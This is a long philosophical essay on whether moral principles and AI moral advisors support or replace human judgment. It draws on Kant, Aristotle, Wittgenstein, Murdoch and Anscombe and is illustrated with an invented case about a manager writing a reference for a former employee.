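# How Moral Principles and Automated Advice Can Support or Replace Human Judgment

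## Three moral principles and the judgment they call for

A moral principle is a general statement of what is right, wrong or required that covers many cases. Three of the best known are the categorical imperative of the German philosopher Immanuel Kant, the principle of utility, and the golden rule. Compost Collective's *Moral Theories* (2025), an introductory chapter for students of applied ethics, warns against the common habit of treating such principles as methods for working out what one ought to do in any given situation. It describes the theories behind them as "valuable tools" for looking at a dilemma from different angles, but adds that applying utilitarianism or Kantian ethics to a specific dilemma does not yield straightforward answers.

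The word "tool" now applies to software too. Over the past decade or so, philosophers have proposed several kinds of artificial moral advisors, AI systems that help people decide moral questions. Such a system might collect information relevant to a decision, make users aware of their biases, and offer advice when they are stuck (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024, *Rage against the authority machines*).

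A principle or a program can be called a moral tool whether it helps a person judge or replaces their judgment. A tool of the second kind produces a result without anyone judging, much as a thermostat keeps a room warm without anyone having to notice the cold. The question is what separates the two kinds of tool, and whether principles are one kind and AI systems the other.

### The three principles

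The categorical imperative comes from Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). Its best-known version, the formula of universal law, says that a person should act only on a maxim that she can at the same time will to "become a universal law" (Lewis White Beck's translation, as reproduced on the quotation site WIST). A maxim is the policy a person acts on. It states what she does, in what circumstances and for what purpose.

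The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham gave the first systematic account of the principle of utility in 1789. In John Stuart Mill's later wording, which Compost Collective quotes, actions are right "in proportion as they tend to promote happiness" and wrong as they tend to produce the reverse. By happiness Mill meant pleasure and the absence of pain.

The golden rule, to treat others as you would want them to treat you, has no single author. Confucius in the *Analects* and the rabbi Hillel in the Talmud each give a negative form of it, and Jesus gives a positive form in the Gospel of Matthew. The philosopher Harry Gensler, whose chronology of the rule appears in part on Luminary Quotes, favours wordings with an extra condition, that a person should treat others only as she is willing to be treated in the same situation.

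Each of the three principles can be stated in one sentence, but none specifies a particular act. Compost Collective makes this point about utilitarianism and Kantian ethics, describing them as formulas that do not specify how to act in concrete circumstances.

### Mara's case

An invented case shows what this filling in involves. When Tom worked for Mara, he missed deadlines for three months while his father was dying. He told her the reason in confidence. Tom now wants to become an ambulance dispatcher, and the new employer has asked Mara for a reference, including whether he is reliable.

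### Judgment and salience

Judgment is the ability to see what a particular situation calls for, including whether and how a principle applies to it. Aristotelian philosophers treat it as part of practical wisdom. *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning in language models, defines practical wisdom partly as the capacity "to discern what is morally relevant in a particular situation".

A person can have the facts and still lack this ability. The philosopher Barbara Herman, in her Tanner Lectures on moral literacy, compares it to an ear for music. Someone who has memorized the titles and dates of all the famous nineteenth-century operas is not musically literate if Mozart and Verdi sound alike to her. Similarly, Mara could know everything in Tom's file and still not see that the employer's question raises a moral problem.

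She would be missing a morally salient feature, which is a fact about a situation that bears on what ought to be done and that a person has to notice. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) gives the example of someone deciding whether to buy a plane ticket or give the money to Doctors Without Borders. The fact that people are dying for want of a doctor bears on the choice, while the doctors' brown eyes and average height of 179 cm do not. This example is easy because nobody is tempted to count height, and the paper concedes that the exact relation between the relevant features and the moral standard is less clear. Mara's case is harder. The missed deadlines, the reason for them, the confidence and the nature of a dispatcher's work might all matter, and she can know this without knowing how much each one does.

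Brian Patrick Green points out in *Artificial Intelligence Decision Making and Moral Deskilling* that people cannot solve an ethical issue they never notice, so noticing has to come before applying any principle. The philosopher Shannon Vallor calls the trained ability to notice such issues moral attention. *Designing a Future Worth Wanting* (2022), which applies Vallor's work to the design of computer interfaces, says that at our best we can also explain why what we notice matters and what to do about it. The paper adds that the right concepts help. A designer who has learned the term "dark pattern", for an interface that tricks its users, can more easily spot one.

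Judgment can take account of morally important facts that a rule leaves out. *Tools of war and virtue* (Hovd, 2023) retells an example from a book by the former US Army Ranger Paul Scharre. In 2004, Scharre was with a sniper team near the border between Afghanistan and Pakistan when a girl of five or six came towards them with a couple of goats. She was spotting for Taliban fighters, which made her a combatant under the laws of war and, technically, a lawful target. When the team later discussed the failed mission, nobody even raised the possibility of shooting her. The law permitted them to shoot but did not require it, so they broke no rule by holding their fire. But a soldier who considered only her legal status would have missed that she was a child, which settled the matter for everyone there.

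### Vallor's claim about fixed principles

In "Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age" (2015), Vallor argues that Kantians and utilitarians, like Aristotelians, can't rely on a formula alone. She writes that acting morally takes "considerable interpretive effort" and attention "to the morally salient features of the given situation" (p. 113). Landes and colleagues quote this passage twice and explain in a footnote that it applies to using Kant's categorical imperative and utilitarian decision rules as much as to virtue ethics.

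The passage belongs to an argument about technology and character. Vallor argues that virtue depends on moral skill, which she calls a "scaffold or stable grafting site" on which virtue may or may not take hold. Skill comes only with practice, which needs suitable conditions and many repetitions. If machines take over the occasions for practice, people may lose their skill in moral judgment, a loss known as moral deskilling. A Kantian or a utilitarian could dismiss this worry if following a fixed principle took no skill, but Vallor argues on page 113 that it does. She also holds that the loss would be bad in itself, even if machines kept people behaving well, because we would be "diminished as creatures" if we could not act justly or compassionately without their help.

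Vallor (2013) had made a similar point about soldiers two years earlier in *The Future of Military Virtue*, arguing that even sound rules of engagement will not prevent disaster when nobody has the moral expertise to apply them.

This argument rests on Aristotle's list of what a virtuous act requires: knowledge, the right motive and a settled character. Hovd thinks the list does not show that a separate layer of moral skills underlies the virtues. He may well be right, but his objection does not undermine the claim about principles. A person who applies a principle has to exercise discernment, whether it is a separate skill or one aspect of a virtue.

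A more direct challenge comes from people who regard at least one of the principles as a calculation. A text published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute calls consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their consequences, "inherently algorithmic". It cites work by Anderson and colleagues on computing the right act under a version of utilitarianism that counts only pleasure and pain. The text argues that a machine would do such calculations more reliably and impartially than any person.

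This is surely correct about the sums. But adding requires a list of the available acts, a list of the people they affect, and an estimate of how much better or worse each person would fare. In Mara's case, somebody has to decide whether people who may one day phone for an ambulance belong on the list, and how to estimate what Tom would lose if she passed on what he told her. Even the unit is open to dispute. *Morality, Machines and the Interpretation Problem* (2021) points out that "happiness" has more than one meaning, and that choosing between them takes a value judgment because the rule does not determine which one to use. Vallor's claim is about these inputs, while the case for the machine is about the arithmetic, so the two conflict less than they seem to. An AI system might learn to supply the inputs too, which would show that a machine can interpret the principle, but not that the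 principle needs no interpretation.

In *Technology and the Virtues* (2016), Vallor gives a further reason to doubt fixed principles. She argues that the effects of new technologies are so hard to foresee that theories built on predicted consequences or moral rules can offer only limited guidance. The book's reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thinks she sometimes overstates the novelty, since the technology of the day has always shaped human activities. The claim on page 113 does not depend on novelty, since being asked for a reference is nothing new.

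### Support and bypass

An aid supports judgment if the person still judges with its help, and bypasses judgment if its answer determines what the person does without them judging.

Landes and colleagues give an everyday example that comes close to this distinction. Sonja and Rahij are deciding whether to go for a walk, and Rahij notices that it has started to rain. He can tell Sonja, who will take his word for it, or he can point at the window so that she turns round and sees for herself. She gains the same knowledge either way, but in the first case it rests on Rahij's reliability and in the second on her own eyes. Even if Rahij tells her, though, Sonja still decides about the walk, so a person can take a fact on trust and still judge what to do about it. Whether an aid supports or bypasses judgment therefore depends on which question it has answered.

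If a colleague asks Mara whether Tom would mind the new employer knowing about his father, the colleague has pointed out a feature of the situation and left the decision to her. But if Mara's office uses software that reads the employer's form, looks up Tom's record and drafts a reply, and she sends the reply without reading it, nobody has judged what it should say. The same software could instead have shown her the three bad months and asked whether she knew of a reason for them.

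Writers on recommender systems, the software that suggests films, products or posts, use the word "bypass" in a similar way. *Are You Sure This is What You Really Want?* argues that the main types of these systems both bypass and wear down the skills people need to form preferences by deliberating. These are separate charges, because whether an aid bypassed judgment depends on how one act came about, and a single bypass may do no lasting harm to anyone's abilities.

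Bypassing a person's judgment isn't always bad, either. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) observes that handing a task to a machine can free a person's judgment for other matters, and that this is a good reason to do so. One concern the paper raises about deskilling is that people may always lose the same narrow skill first. If a program counts the deadlines Tom missed, Mara gives up nothing she needs to write the reference.

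An aid can fail to support judgment even when a human being is involved. Vallor describes operators who supervise semi-autonomous weapons and have a fraction of a second to veto an attack. The operator formally decides, but has no time to examine the features that would justify the attack or rule it out. Vallor would prefer AI systems that give soldiers better information about the morally salient features of the battlefield. In Green's civilian version of this idea, AI filters out distractions and highlights ethical issues but does not make the decisions.

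People can also bypass judgment without a machine. Vallor, who credits the point to Don Howard, notes that an army can encourage its soldiers to replace complex moral reasoning with legalistic templates and decision trees. A moral principle can replace judgment in the same way, though Kant meant his to guide it. In the preface to the *Groundwork*, he describes the supreme principle of morals as a "guiding thread" and the highest norm of correct judgment, which presupposes that somebody is judging. But a manager who has learned "never lie" as a complete instruction may write down that Tom missed his deadlines and think no further. The principle will then have determined the act as fully as the software that drafted the reply did.

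## Why a rule does not settle its own application

A manager who treats "never lie" as a complete instruction expects more than any rule can provide. Kant explained why in 1781 in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (A132–134/B171–174). The book is about knowledge, and his argument there covers rules in general, including those of medicine and law.

### Kant's regress argument

The argument has four steps.

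1. A rule is general. It describes the cases it covers and does not pick them out one by one.
2. Anyone who uses a rule therefore has to decide whether the case at hand fits the description.
3. A second rule might guide that decision. But the second rule would be general too, and somebody would have to decide whether it fits the case.
4. A third rule would leave the same gap, and so would every rule after it. Since people do manage to apply rules, they must at some point decide that a case falls under a rule without a further rule to tell them so.

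Kant calls the ability that ends this regress the power of judgment. He defines it as the capacity "to distinguish whether something falls under a given rule", in the wording of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology*. This ability is narrower than seeing what a situation calls for, because it starts with a given rule.

Suppose Mara accepts the rule that people should keep confidences, but isn't sure whether she would break it by writing that Tom had "family difficulties". She might define breaking a confidence as revealing something the other person wanted to keep private. Then she has to decide whether such a vague phrase reveals anything, and whether Tom would want to hide the difficulties from an employer who will otherwise think him careless. Extra rules are still useful. Each definition in a legal code answers some questions, but somebody still has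 to decide how the last one applies.

Kant's account of the syllogism shows where this work takes place. *On Act-Types and Act-Tokens* (Dunn, 2026) explains that Kant assigns each part of a syllogism to a different mental ability. The understanding supplies the general rule, "all human beings are mortal", judgment supplies the premise that Socrates is a human being, and reason draws the conclusion. The premise about Socrates is so obvious that nobody notices any judging, but in Mara's case the middle premise is nearly the whole problem. If it is wrong to break a confidence, and this sentence would break one, anybody can draw the conclusion, but Mara can't use logic to determine whether the sentence would break one.

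Kant says that a physician, a judge or a statesman may know the rules of his field well enough to teach them and still misapply them. In Dunn's version, a doctor understands what typhoid is but cannot diagnose a patient who has it, and a lawyer understands the difference between homicide and manslaughter but cannot tell which applies to the defendant. Kant thinks such a person may lack the natural talent to recognize an instance of a rule that he understands in the abstract, or may not have had enough practice with examples and real cases. He calls the lack of this talent stupidity, and says that it has no remedy and is common among the learned.

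Kant concludes that judgment can be exercised but not taught. A teacher can give a student rules, but the student has to supply the ability to use them. Examples help, as a go-cart, the wheeled frame in which toddlers once learned to walk, helped a child. But he cautions that an example seldom fits its rule exactly, and that people who lean on examples get used to treating rules as formulas. If exercise is the only way to sharpen judgment, Vallor's worry about machines taking over the occasions for practice applies directly to judgment.

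Kant later applied the argument to ethics. In 1793 he answered the critic Garve, who had objected that his moral theory might be sound in theory but would not work in practice. According to the Encyclopedia of Ethics' *Theory and practice* (2001), Kant replied that there is always a gap between the two, and that a general rule "must be supplemented by an act of judgement" that separates the instances the rule covers from the rest.

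Dunn finds a further gap between choosing a type of act and doing a particular one. Suppose Mara has decided that the rule applies and that she will keep Tom's confidence. "Keeping a confidence" is an act-type, which many people can perform on many occasions. An act-token is one particular action at one particular time. Mara could leave the question blank, phone the employer, or ask Tom for permission to explain, and each of these would keep the confidence. Dunn argues that in Kant's scheme practical reason settles which types of act are right, while judgment picks the token. The Kantian philosopher Onora O'Neill rejects this description because a particular act doesn't exist until someone has done it, so there is nothing yet to pick. O'Neill is right that Mara can't inspect a letter she hasn't written. But any description Mara settles on, however detailed, will still leave open some of what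 she does, such as the exact sentence she writes.

### Judging without a rule in hand

In the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), Kant distinguished two uses of the power of judgment. In determining judgment, a person already has the rule or concept and asks whether the case falls under it. In reflecting judgment, she has only the case and looks for a concept or rule that fits it. Dunn illustrates this with a coffee mug. Someone who has the concept can say at once that the object on the desk is a mug, while someone who has never seen one has to compare a few mugs before arriving at the concept.

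The same distinction applies to moral concepts. A designer who knows the term "dark pattern" uses determining judgment when she recognizes a new one. Whoever first noticed that a hidden unsubscribe link and a misleading checkbox were the same sort of trick used reflecting judgment, because they had the cases but no concept that covered them. The regress argument is about determining judgment, since it begins with a rule that somebody wants to apply. Reflecting judgment needs no such argument because it starts without a rule.

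Kant developed the idea of reflecting judgment mainly for beauty and for purposes in nature, and philosophers disagree about whether it belongs in ethics. Vaccarino Bremner (2022), in *Practical judgment as reflective judgment*, discusses the best-known attempt to apply it to ethics, by the political philosopher Hannah Arendt. Arendt had in mind Adolf Eichmann, who believed he was acting on Kantian principles while organizing the murder of Jews. She thought people need to be able to judge particular cases without bringing them under general rules to resist such evil, because people can learn rules until they become habits and then exchange those habits for others.

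Vaccarino Bremner thinks this goes too far, because reflecting judgment aims to find a new concept or rule beyond the particular case. On her account, a case that fits none of a person's maxims can lead the person to revise them, so principles and cases depend on each other. Mara's maxim may always have been to answer questions about former staff from the record. If Tom's reference makes her uneasy, she may adopt a different maxim, to check first whether the record leaves out the explanation. This seems more realistic than Arendt's account, because people usually learn something general from a difficult case.

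### Aristotle on equity

The professional in Kant's examples fails to see which rule covers the case. In *Of equity*, the tenth chapter of Book V of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle discusses cases that a rule plainly covers, but where following the rule would be wrong.

Aristotle argues that a lawgiver has to speak in general terms, even about matters where no general statement is correct in every case. The lawgiver therefore lays down what holds in most cases, knowing there will be exceptions. When one arises, the equitable person corrects the law by asking what the lawgiver would have said if he had been present and had thought of the case. Aristotle compares this to the leaden rule that masons used in the Lesbian style of building, a measuring strip of soft metal that bent to follow the outline of each stone.

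Aristotle denies that the lawgiver should have drafted the law better. The fault, he writes, "lies not in the law, nor in the lawgiver", but in the subject matter, because human actions vary too much for anyone to list the exceptions beforehand. He gives little argument for this, and a drafter could always add the latest exception to the text. But somebody must first recognize that the existing text gives the wrong result in a particular case, and they cannot learn that from the text itself.

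One danger of equity is that people will find exceptions that suit them. Aristotle partly guards against this by describing the equitable person as someone who takes less than his due even though the law is on his side. The sniper team in Scharre's story fits this description well, since they had a legal right to shoot the girl and did not use it. A manager who bends the rules on references to get rid of a troublesome employee does not fit it.

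### Wittgenstein on following a rule

The gap between rule and case is perhaps unsurprising in law and medicine, where categories are loosely defined, but Ludwig Wittgenstein found it even in a rule as exact as "add 2". In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) he imagines a pupil who has learned to write out the series 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on. The pupil continues correctly up to 1000 and then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher protests, the pupil insists that he is going on in the same way. He has understood the instruction as other people would understand "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000". All the examples he has seen fit his version, and he can misunderstand any further explanation just as he misunderstood the instruction.

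Wittgenstein states the resulting paradox in section 201. A rule could not determine any course of action, because "every course of action can be made out to accord with the rule". This is Kant's regress with interpretations in place of rules, since each interpretation needs a further interpretation. Wittgenstein answers that the paradox rests on a misunderstanding. *The Paradox in PU § 201* identifies his target as the idea that an act of interpretation must always come between an expression and its use. People can grasp a rule without interpreting it, and they show this grasp in what they call obeying the rule and going against it. A person who is repeatedly asked why she follows a rule as she does eventually runs out of reasons and can only say that this is what she does.

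In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke drew a more alarming lesson from a sceptical argument he found in Wittgenstein, which concludes that no fact about a speaker's behaviour, mind or social life determines what she means by her words. Kripke was careful to present this as Wittgenstein's argument "as it struck Kripke", a phrase quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes Kripke's book as the most widely discussed commentary on the subject.

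The sceptic exposes an assumption that Kant took for granted in his fourth step, that people do manage to apply rules. Without it, the first three steps support the conclusion that nobody ever really applies a rule. Readers who think Wittgenstein meant to dissolve the paradox can also keep the assumption, but they explain differently how people apply rules. Kant thought the regress ends in an individual's talent, whereas on this reading of Wittgenstein it ends in a practice, in people who have had similar training and go on in the same way, so a person's judgment depends partly on the people she learned it from.

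### Why sums cause so little trouble

Pupils like Wittgenstein's are very rare, though. Almost everyone who learns to add goes on in the same way, and when two people get different totals, they check their working until one of them finds the mistake. If the regress applies to "add 2" as much as to "keep confidences", it can't explain why moral rules are hard to apply.

This objection is correct. The regress shows that every use of a rule includes a step that no rule governs, but not that the step is difficult. In arithmetic the step is so easy that people forget it is there, and a critic of Vallor could say the same of moral rules. Her claim that moral rules take considerable interpretive effort needs support from features of ethics that arithmetic lacks.

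The most important of these is probably that a moral question has no fixed list of inputs. Only the two numbers affect the answer when somebody adds 68 and 57, but no one could list beforehand everything that might matter when Mara wonders whether to mention the three bad months. The answer could depend on how Tom has worked since, whether new dispatchers have a supervisor beside them, or whether he has already told the employer himself, and she may not know which of these to ask about.

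Aristotle's exceptions have no counterpart in arithmetic either. A person who adds correctly always gets the right total, but an official can apply a law exactly as written and still do someone an injustice.

The British philosopher and novelist Iris Murdoch suggested a further difference. She thought that a person can keep deepening her grasp of a moral concept throughout her life. Most people, by contrast, fully grasp "plus" by the age of ten. *The Case of M and D in Context* (Jamieson, 2020) explains Murdoch's idea with the concept of love. A child might learn the word from the nursery rhyme in which Mary's lamb loves Mary and follows her to school. By forty, she is likely to know that a former lover who follows Mary about is not showing love. If Murdoch is right, agreement among competent speakers settles less in ethics than in arithmetic, because someone who disagrees with everyone else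 may have understood the concept better than they have. Murdoch accepted that this made her view of morality less democratic than some philosophers would like. Her view also reassures people who wrongly believe they understand a concept better than everyone else.

There is no sharp line between applying a moral rule and doing arithmetic. Many moral rules are as easy to apply as a sum, and Mara needs no special discernment to see that forging a reference would be dishonest. Counting can also take judgment, since to count missed deadlines she has to decide whether to include a report that arrived an hour late.

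### Whether only people can judge

The regress argument shows that judgment requires more than rules, but it leaves open who or what can supply the rest. Its four steps do not mention human beings, and they do not establish that computers only follow rules and so can't judge. Kant called the missing ability "mother wit" and plainly had people in mind, but he gave no argument here that only people could have it.

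In *Moral particularism and transduction*, the philosopher Gilbert Harman asks whether someone can reasonably reach a moral judgment about a particular case without relying, even tacitly, on an exceptionless general principle. He thinks they can, and his reason comes from statistical learning theory, the mathematics of learning from examples. Some of its methods work out a general rule from known cases and then apply it to a new one. Others go straight from the known cases to the new case, which is called transduction, and these can be more effective. Harman adds that whether people ever reason like this is a difficult empirical question.

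A learning program does consist entirely of rules, as a defender of human judgment might point out, but they are rules about numbers, and none of them mentions confidences or missed deadlines. The program carries out their steps without having to interpret them, much as nerve cells work without consulting the laws of chemistry. Mara, however, has to work out what a principle requires, and the regress arises only for someone who has to do that.

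Whether a machine follows rules in the full sense is a separate question. Reiland's *Rule-Following II* describes rule-following as cases in which people seem both guided and "normatively" constrained by something general. A calculator's results agree with the rules of addition, but it is much less clear that the rules guide it. The regress argument can't settle whether rules guide a machine. It also can't show that any particular system judges well, which requires tests of moral sensitivity.

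The regress argument also can't show that any particular person judges well. Wittgenstein's pupil confidently goes on without a further rule and gets it wrong. Tossing a coin would end the regress too. A step taken without a rule counts as good judgment only if the person or system taking it gets cases right, including cases unlike those they learned from.

### Failing to notice

Kant's argument starts with someone who has a case in front of her and a rule in mind. In *Moral perception and particularity*, the American philosopher Lawrence Blum examines what comes before that. He criticizes moral philosophers for concentrating on rules, choice and obligation while paying little attention to how a particular person comes to see a situation in a particular way. Someone may reason well and test her maxims by the strictest standards, but this will do little good if she doesn't recognize the situations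 that call for them.

In Blum's example, John and Joan are sitting on the subway, and a woman is standing near them with two full shopping bags. John sees the woman and her bags, but her discomfort does not register with him. Joan is aware that the woman is uncomfortable.

John and Joan are looking at the same person, and their principles may be equally good. Suppose both believe that people should help others when they can easily do so. Joan can ask whether the principle applies here, since the woman may be getting off at the next stop or may be embarrassed by an offer. John never reaches this question, which is the second step of Kant's argument. Unlike Kant's physician, he hasn't misapplied his principle, because it never occurred to him that there was anything to apply it to. He could go through life like this and sincerely believe that he had always lived up to it.

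Another rule, such as "look out for people in discomfort", might help John, and a notice on the train asking passengers to give up their seats serves that purpose. But he still has to recognize discomfort in a stranger's posture. Kant found a gap between a rule and a case, but John's difficulty comes earlier, because he has to notice the discomfort before he can see that there is a case to apply the rule to.

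O'Neill accepts that noticing matters but denies that it is part of practical judgment. She calls it a preliminary to action, a kind of early warning system. People can't consider whether to stop bullying until they notice it, and they must then still decide whether to intervene. Vaccarino Bremner replies that the decision is often partly made by then. A teacher who sees a playground scene as bullying already has a reason to step in, while one who sees it as teasing may laugh it off.

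The disagreement is partly about the word "practical". O'Neill is right that Joan hasn't decided anything just by seeing that the woman is uncomfortable. But a description such as "bullying" both alerts someone to a problem and indicates what sort of response would fit. Blum's main point also holds whatever this step is called. In a sentence quoted in *Murdoch's metaethics* (Macey-Dare, 2025), he says that a person thinks there is something to deliberate about "because the situation is seen in a certain way". Barbara Herman had already tried to make room for this within Kantian ethics with what she called rules of moral salience, which people absorb as they grow up. John McDowell had treated virtue as a kind of sensitivity to what situations require.

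### Seeing someone wrongly

John overlooks something, whereas the woman in Murdoch's best-known example, from her essay "The Idea of Perfection", looks closely and sees the wrong thing. Blum retells the example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Iris Murdoch*.

A mother-in-law, M, thinks that her son has married beneath him. She finds her daughter-in-law, D, brusque, sometimes rude and "always tiresomely juvenile". M is too well brought up to show this, and she behaves impeccably to D throughout. Murdoch supposes that D has moved abroad or died, so that nothing in the story depends on outward behaviour. M could easily have kept this opinion of her. But M is capable of self-criticism, and she realises that she may be snobbish and is certainly jealous. She makes herself look again at the D she remembers, and gradually comes to find her "not undignified but spontaneous", and youthful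 rather than childish.

Murdoch was arguing most directly against the view, common among philosophers of her time, that morality is about choices and actions. M has chosen nothing and done nothing that anyone could observe, yet it seems plain that she has made moral progress. Murdoch called what M does attention, a word she took from the French philosopher Simone Weil, and defined it as "a just and loving gaze directed upon an individual reality".

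M's mistake also bears on the regress. As Jamieson points out, M learns no new facts about D. She replaces one set of concepts with another, and words such as "rude" and "spontaneous" both describe and evaluate a person. If M had applied the rule that one needn't confide in rude people, she would have validly concluded from "D is rude" that she needn't confide in D. Her mistake was in the premise, which judgment supplies, and she made it even though she knew what "rude" means.

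Kant's two explanations for bad judgment, lack of talent and lack of practice, do not fit M. She is intelligent, and years of family dinners have given her plenty of practice. More practice might even have made her judgment worse, since her jealousy would have led her to see further evidence of D's bad manners at every dinner. Murdoch thought that the main obstacle to seeing other people truly is the self, with its fantasies and its wish to be at the centre. If so, practice alone is not enough to improve judgment. A person also has to question her own first description, as M did. Mara might ask herself whether she would have called Tom "unreliable" if his absences had not left her with his work.

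The American philosopher Stanley Cavell was unimpressed by Murdoch's example because he saw in it a woman overcoming her snobbery in one case, with no deeper change in how she understands herself or her world. Jamieson answers that M's second look requires humility and a better grasp of concepts she had used conventionally all her life, and that both would carry over to other people. That may be so, but Murdoch doesn't show M doing any better with anyone else.

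A more serious difficulty is how M could know that her second view is the true one. Murdoch stipulates that it is, and admits that it need not have been. A kind woman who talked herself into admiring a daughter-in-law who really was unpleasant might make the same inner effort and feel just as sure of the result. Attention can correct a distortion caused by M's jealousy, because she can notice that she is jealous, but it is less obvious that it can correct one she shares with everyone around her. In *Iris Murdoch and the Prospects for Critical Moral Perception* (2012), Bridget Clarke concedes that Murdoch gives people no viewpoint outside the norms of their society, but argues that she gives them considerable resources for criticizing those norms. M's progress begins with one of these resources, the word "snobbish", which she already had and only needed to apply to herself.

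## Kant's test and the description of the act

M went wrong in how she described another person. Kant's best-known moral test also starts from a description, because the person using it first has to say what she proposes to do. Kant thought the test was easy. He writes in the *Groundwork* that he needs no great insight to know how to act, and only has to ask whether he could also will that his maxim become a universal law. How easy the test is depends largely on where the maxim comes from.

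### The false promise

Kant's example is a man who needs money. Nobody will lend him any unless he promises to repay it by a certain date, and he knows he will not be able to.

He first states his maxim, which in Kant's version is that whenever he believes himself short of money, he will borrow some and promise to pay it back, although he knows he never will. He then imagines a world in which everyone who needs money acts on this maxim, as reliably as if it were a law of nature. Lenders in that world would know that such promises mean nothing and would laugh at anyone who made one. So he can't consistently suppose both that everyone follows his maxim and that it still gets him the money. Kant scholars call this a contradiction in conception, and a maxim that leads to one is forbidden.

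Kant's test shows that this man's plan to lie works only because most people don't do the same. Kant isn't predicting that the lie will ruin the practice of lending. It will probably work, and other people will go on keeping their promises. Nor is Kant warning the man that he may lose his good name, which would only be a reason to be careful.

A maxim can also pass this check and fail a later one. Kant imagines a prosperous man who decides never to help anyone in trouble. A world in which everybody lived like that could exist, and Kant thinks the human race would survive in it. But the man can't will such a world, because he will sometimes need help himself and would have given up any hope of getting it. This is a contradiction in the will. This test sounds like the golden rule, though Kant denied that the two were the same.

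### Anscombe's objection

In *Modern Moral Philosophy*, the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1958) argued that Kant's rule about maxims is "useless without stipulations as to what shall count as a relevant description". She wrote that his convictions about lying were so strict that it never occurred to him that a lie might be relevantly described as "a lie in such-and-such circumstances".

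One act can have many true descriptions. O'Neill (2004) illustrates this in *Modern moral philosophy and the problem of relevant descriptions* with an example from Anscombe's book *Intention*. By moving his arm up and down, a man is pumping water into a cistern, poisoning the water supply of a villa, poisoning the people who live there, and killing a group of war criminals. Vaccarino Bremner points out that everyone could act on the maxim of moving their arm, but a maxim of fatally poisoning the inhabitants of the house fails. The result of Kant's test therefore depends on which description the man tests.

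Someone who wants a particular answer from Kant's test can exploit the choice of how to describe the act. Vaccarino Bremner cites an example from the Kant scholar Allen Wood, in which a man's maxim is to promise falsely if the date is Tuesday, August 21, and the lender is called Hildreth Milton Flitcraft. If everyone acted on that maxim, Flitcraft would be cheated but promising would survive, so the maxim passes, even though the test was supposed to rule out such lies. The test can also reject innocent maxims. A collector does nothing wrong by buying clockwork trains and never selling them, but the maxim fails because if nobody sold the trains, nobody could buy them.

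Kantians have a good answer to the Flitcraft case. A maxim is the policy a person really acts on, so it includes only details that play a part in the person's reasons. This borrower would have tried a neighbour on Wednesday if Flitcraft had been out. He doesn't care about the name or the date, so neither belongs in his maxim.

O'Neill later went further and argued that maxims are only very general policies for living. But according to the Kant scholar Henry Allison, this doesn't fit some of Kant's own examples, such as the fairly specific maxim about borrowing money. Kantians disagree widely about what a maxim is. Dunn cites a survey of the literature that found no fewer than eight views.

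Requiring people to describe their acts honestly rules out descriptions invented to pass Kant's test, but it doesn't help a person who has more than one honest description of what she is doing.

### Mara's two descriptions

Suppose Mara decides to write that Tom is reliable and leave out both the missed deadlines and his father's illness. If she mentioned the deadlines, the employer would ask about them, and she couldn't explain them without revealing what Tom had told her.

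She might describe this as keeping a confidence. Her maxim would then be that when an employee tells her about a private trouble, she leaves anything that would expose it out of the reference. If every manager did this, employees would still confide in their managers and the maxim would still work, so it passes Kant's test.

She might also describe it as hiding a risk from an employer. Her maxim would then be to leave out anything that may count against a former member of staff, to help them get the job. If every referee did this, employers would stop believing references, and leaving things out would no longer help anybody. This maxim fails in the same way as the false promise.

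Both descriptions are sincere. Mara cares about Tom's trust, and she also knows that somebody could die if a dispatcher falls behind. She could try to combine the two descriptions in one maxim, to leave out a bad spell whenever the reason for it was told to her in confidence. If everyone did that, employers would trust references a little less, but probably still enough for leaving things out to serve its purpose. So this maxim might pass Kant's test, but she can't learn from the test whether it is the right maxim to use or whether she should add still more detail to it.

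Mara can ask whether each description is true. "Hiding a risk" is accurate only if Tom's three bad months while his father was dying are evidence of how he would cope at an emergency desk. If she decides they aren't, she can drop that description and the failed maxim along with it. But then she has answered much of the moral question before using the test.

She would still have to do this work under a different moral theory. Anscombe made the same complaint about Mill, and O'Neill argues that the problem affects nearly every approach to ethics, including the Aristotelian one that Anscombe thought more promising. This is a fair reply to Anscombe, but it doesn't tell a Kantian how to choose a description. Four Kantian philosophers have said more about where judgment is needed.

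### Herman on moral training

Barbara Herman answers that people come to the test already trained. As children they absorb rules of moral salience, which make them alert to what she calls "moral danger". A child who has often heard that telling secrets is mean will grow into an adult who hesitates when somebody asks about a colleague's family. The rules make Mara notice that an act may need a justification, and she then uses the test to determine whether she has one. The rules themselves impose no duties. "Filling in a form" is also a true description of what she is doing, but a person with a decent upbringing would see that it leaves out what matters.

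O'Neill asks how much is left for the categorical imperative to do once we have applied these rules, and what reason we have to think they pick out the right descriptions. Mara was presumably brought up to be wary both of telling secrets and of misleading people, so her upbringing would help her notice both descriptions but not choose between them. Vaccarino Bremner adds that the rules have little basis in what Kant wrote. Herman tries to derive them from Kant's claim that everyone is conscious of the moral law, but in the passage she relies on, Kant goes straight on to the formula of universal law.

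Upbringing can also be bad. Herman (1997) acknowledges in *Moral Literacy* that people reach adulthood with "faults they inherit" and some values from unjust institutions. A manager who grew up believing that employees have no right to privacy would feel no hesitation about Tom's secret.

Herman's later work partly answers this. In a review of *Moral Literacy*, the 2007 book that grew out of these lectures, Adrienne Martin explains that, for Herman, a person with basic moral skills is also obliged to examine and reform herself. She should be ready to change how she sees things when she learns new moral facts, such as harms that feminist writers on pornography made visible. This improves on the idea that childhood fixes what an adult can notice. But people inspect their own training with the abilities that training gave them, so they will often need somebody else to point out what they have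 missed.

### O'Neill on acting under several principles

O'Neill treats noticing as a mere preliminary to practical judgment, and she takes the same view of Herman's rules. She compares people who concentrate on reading situations well to connoisseurs, who appraise things but do not have to make them.

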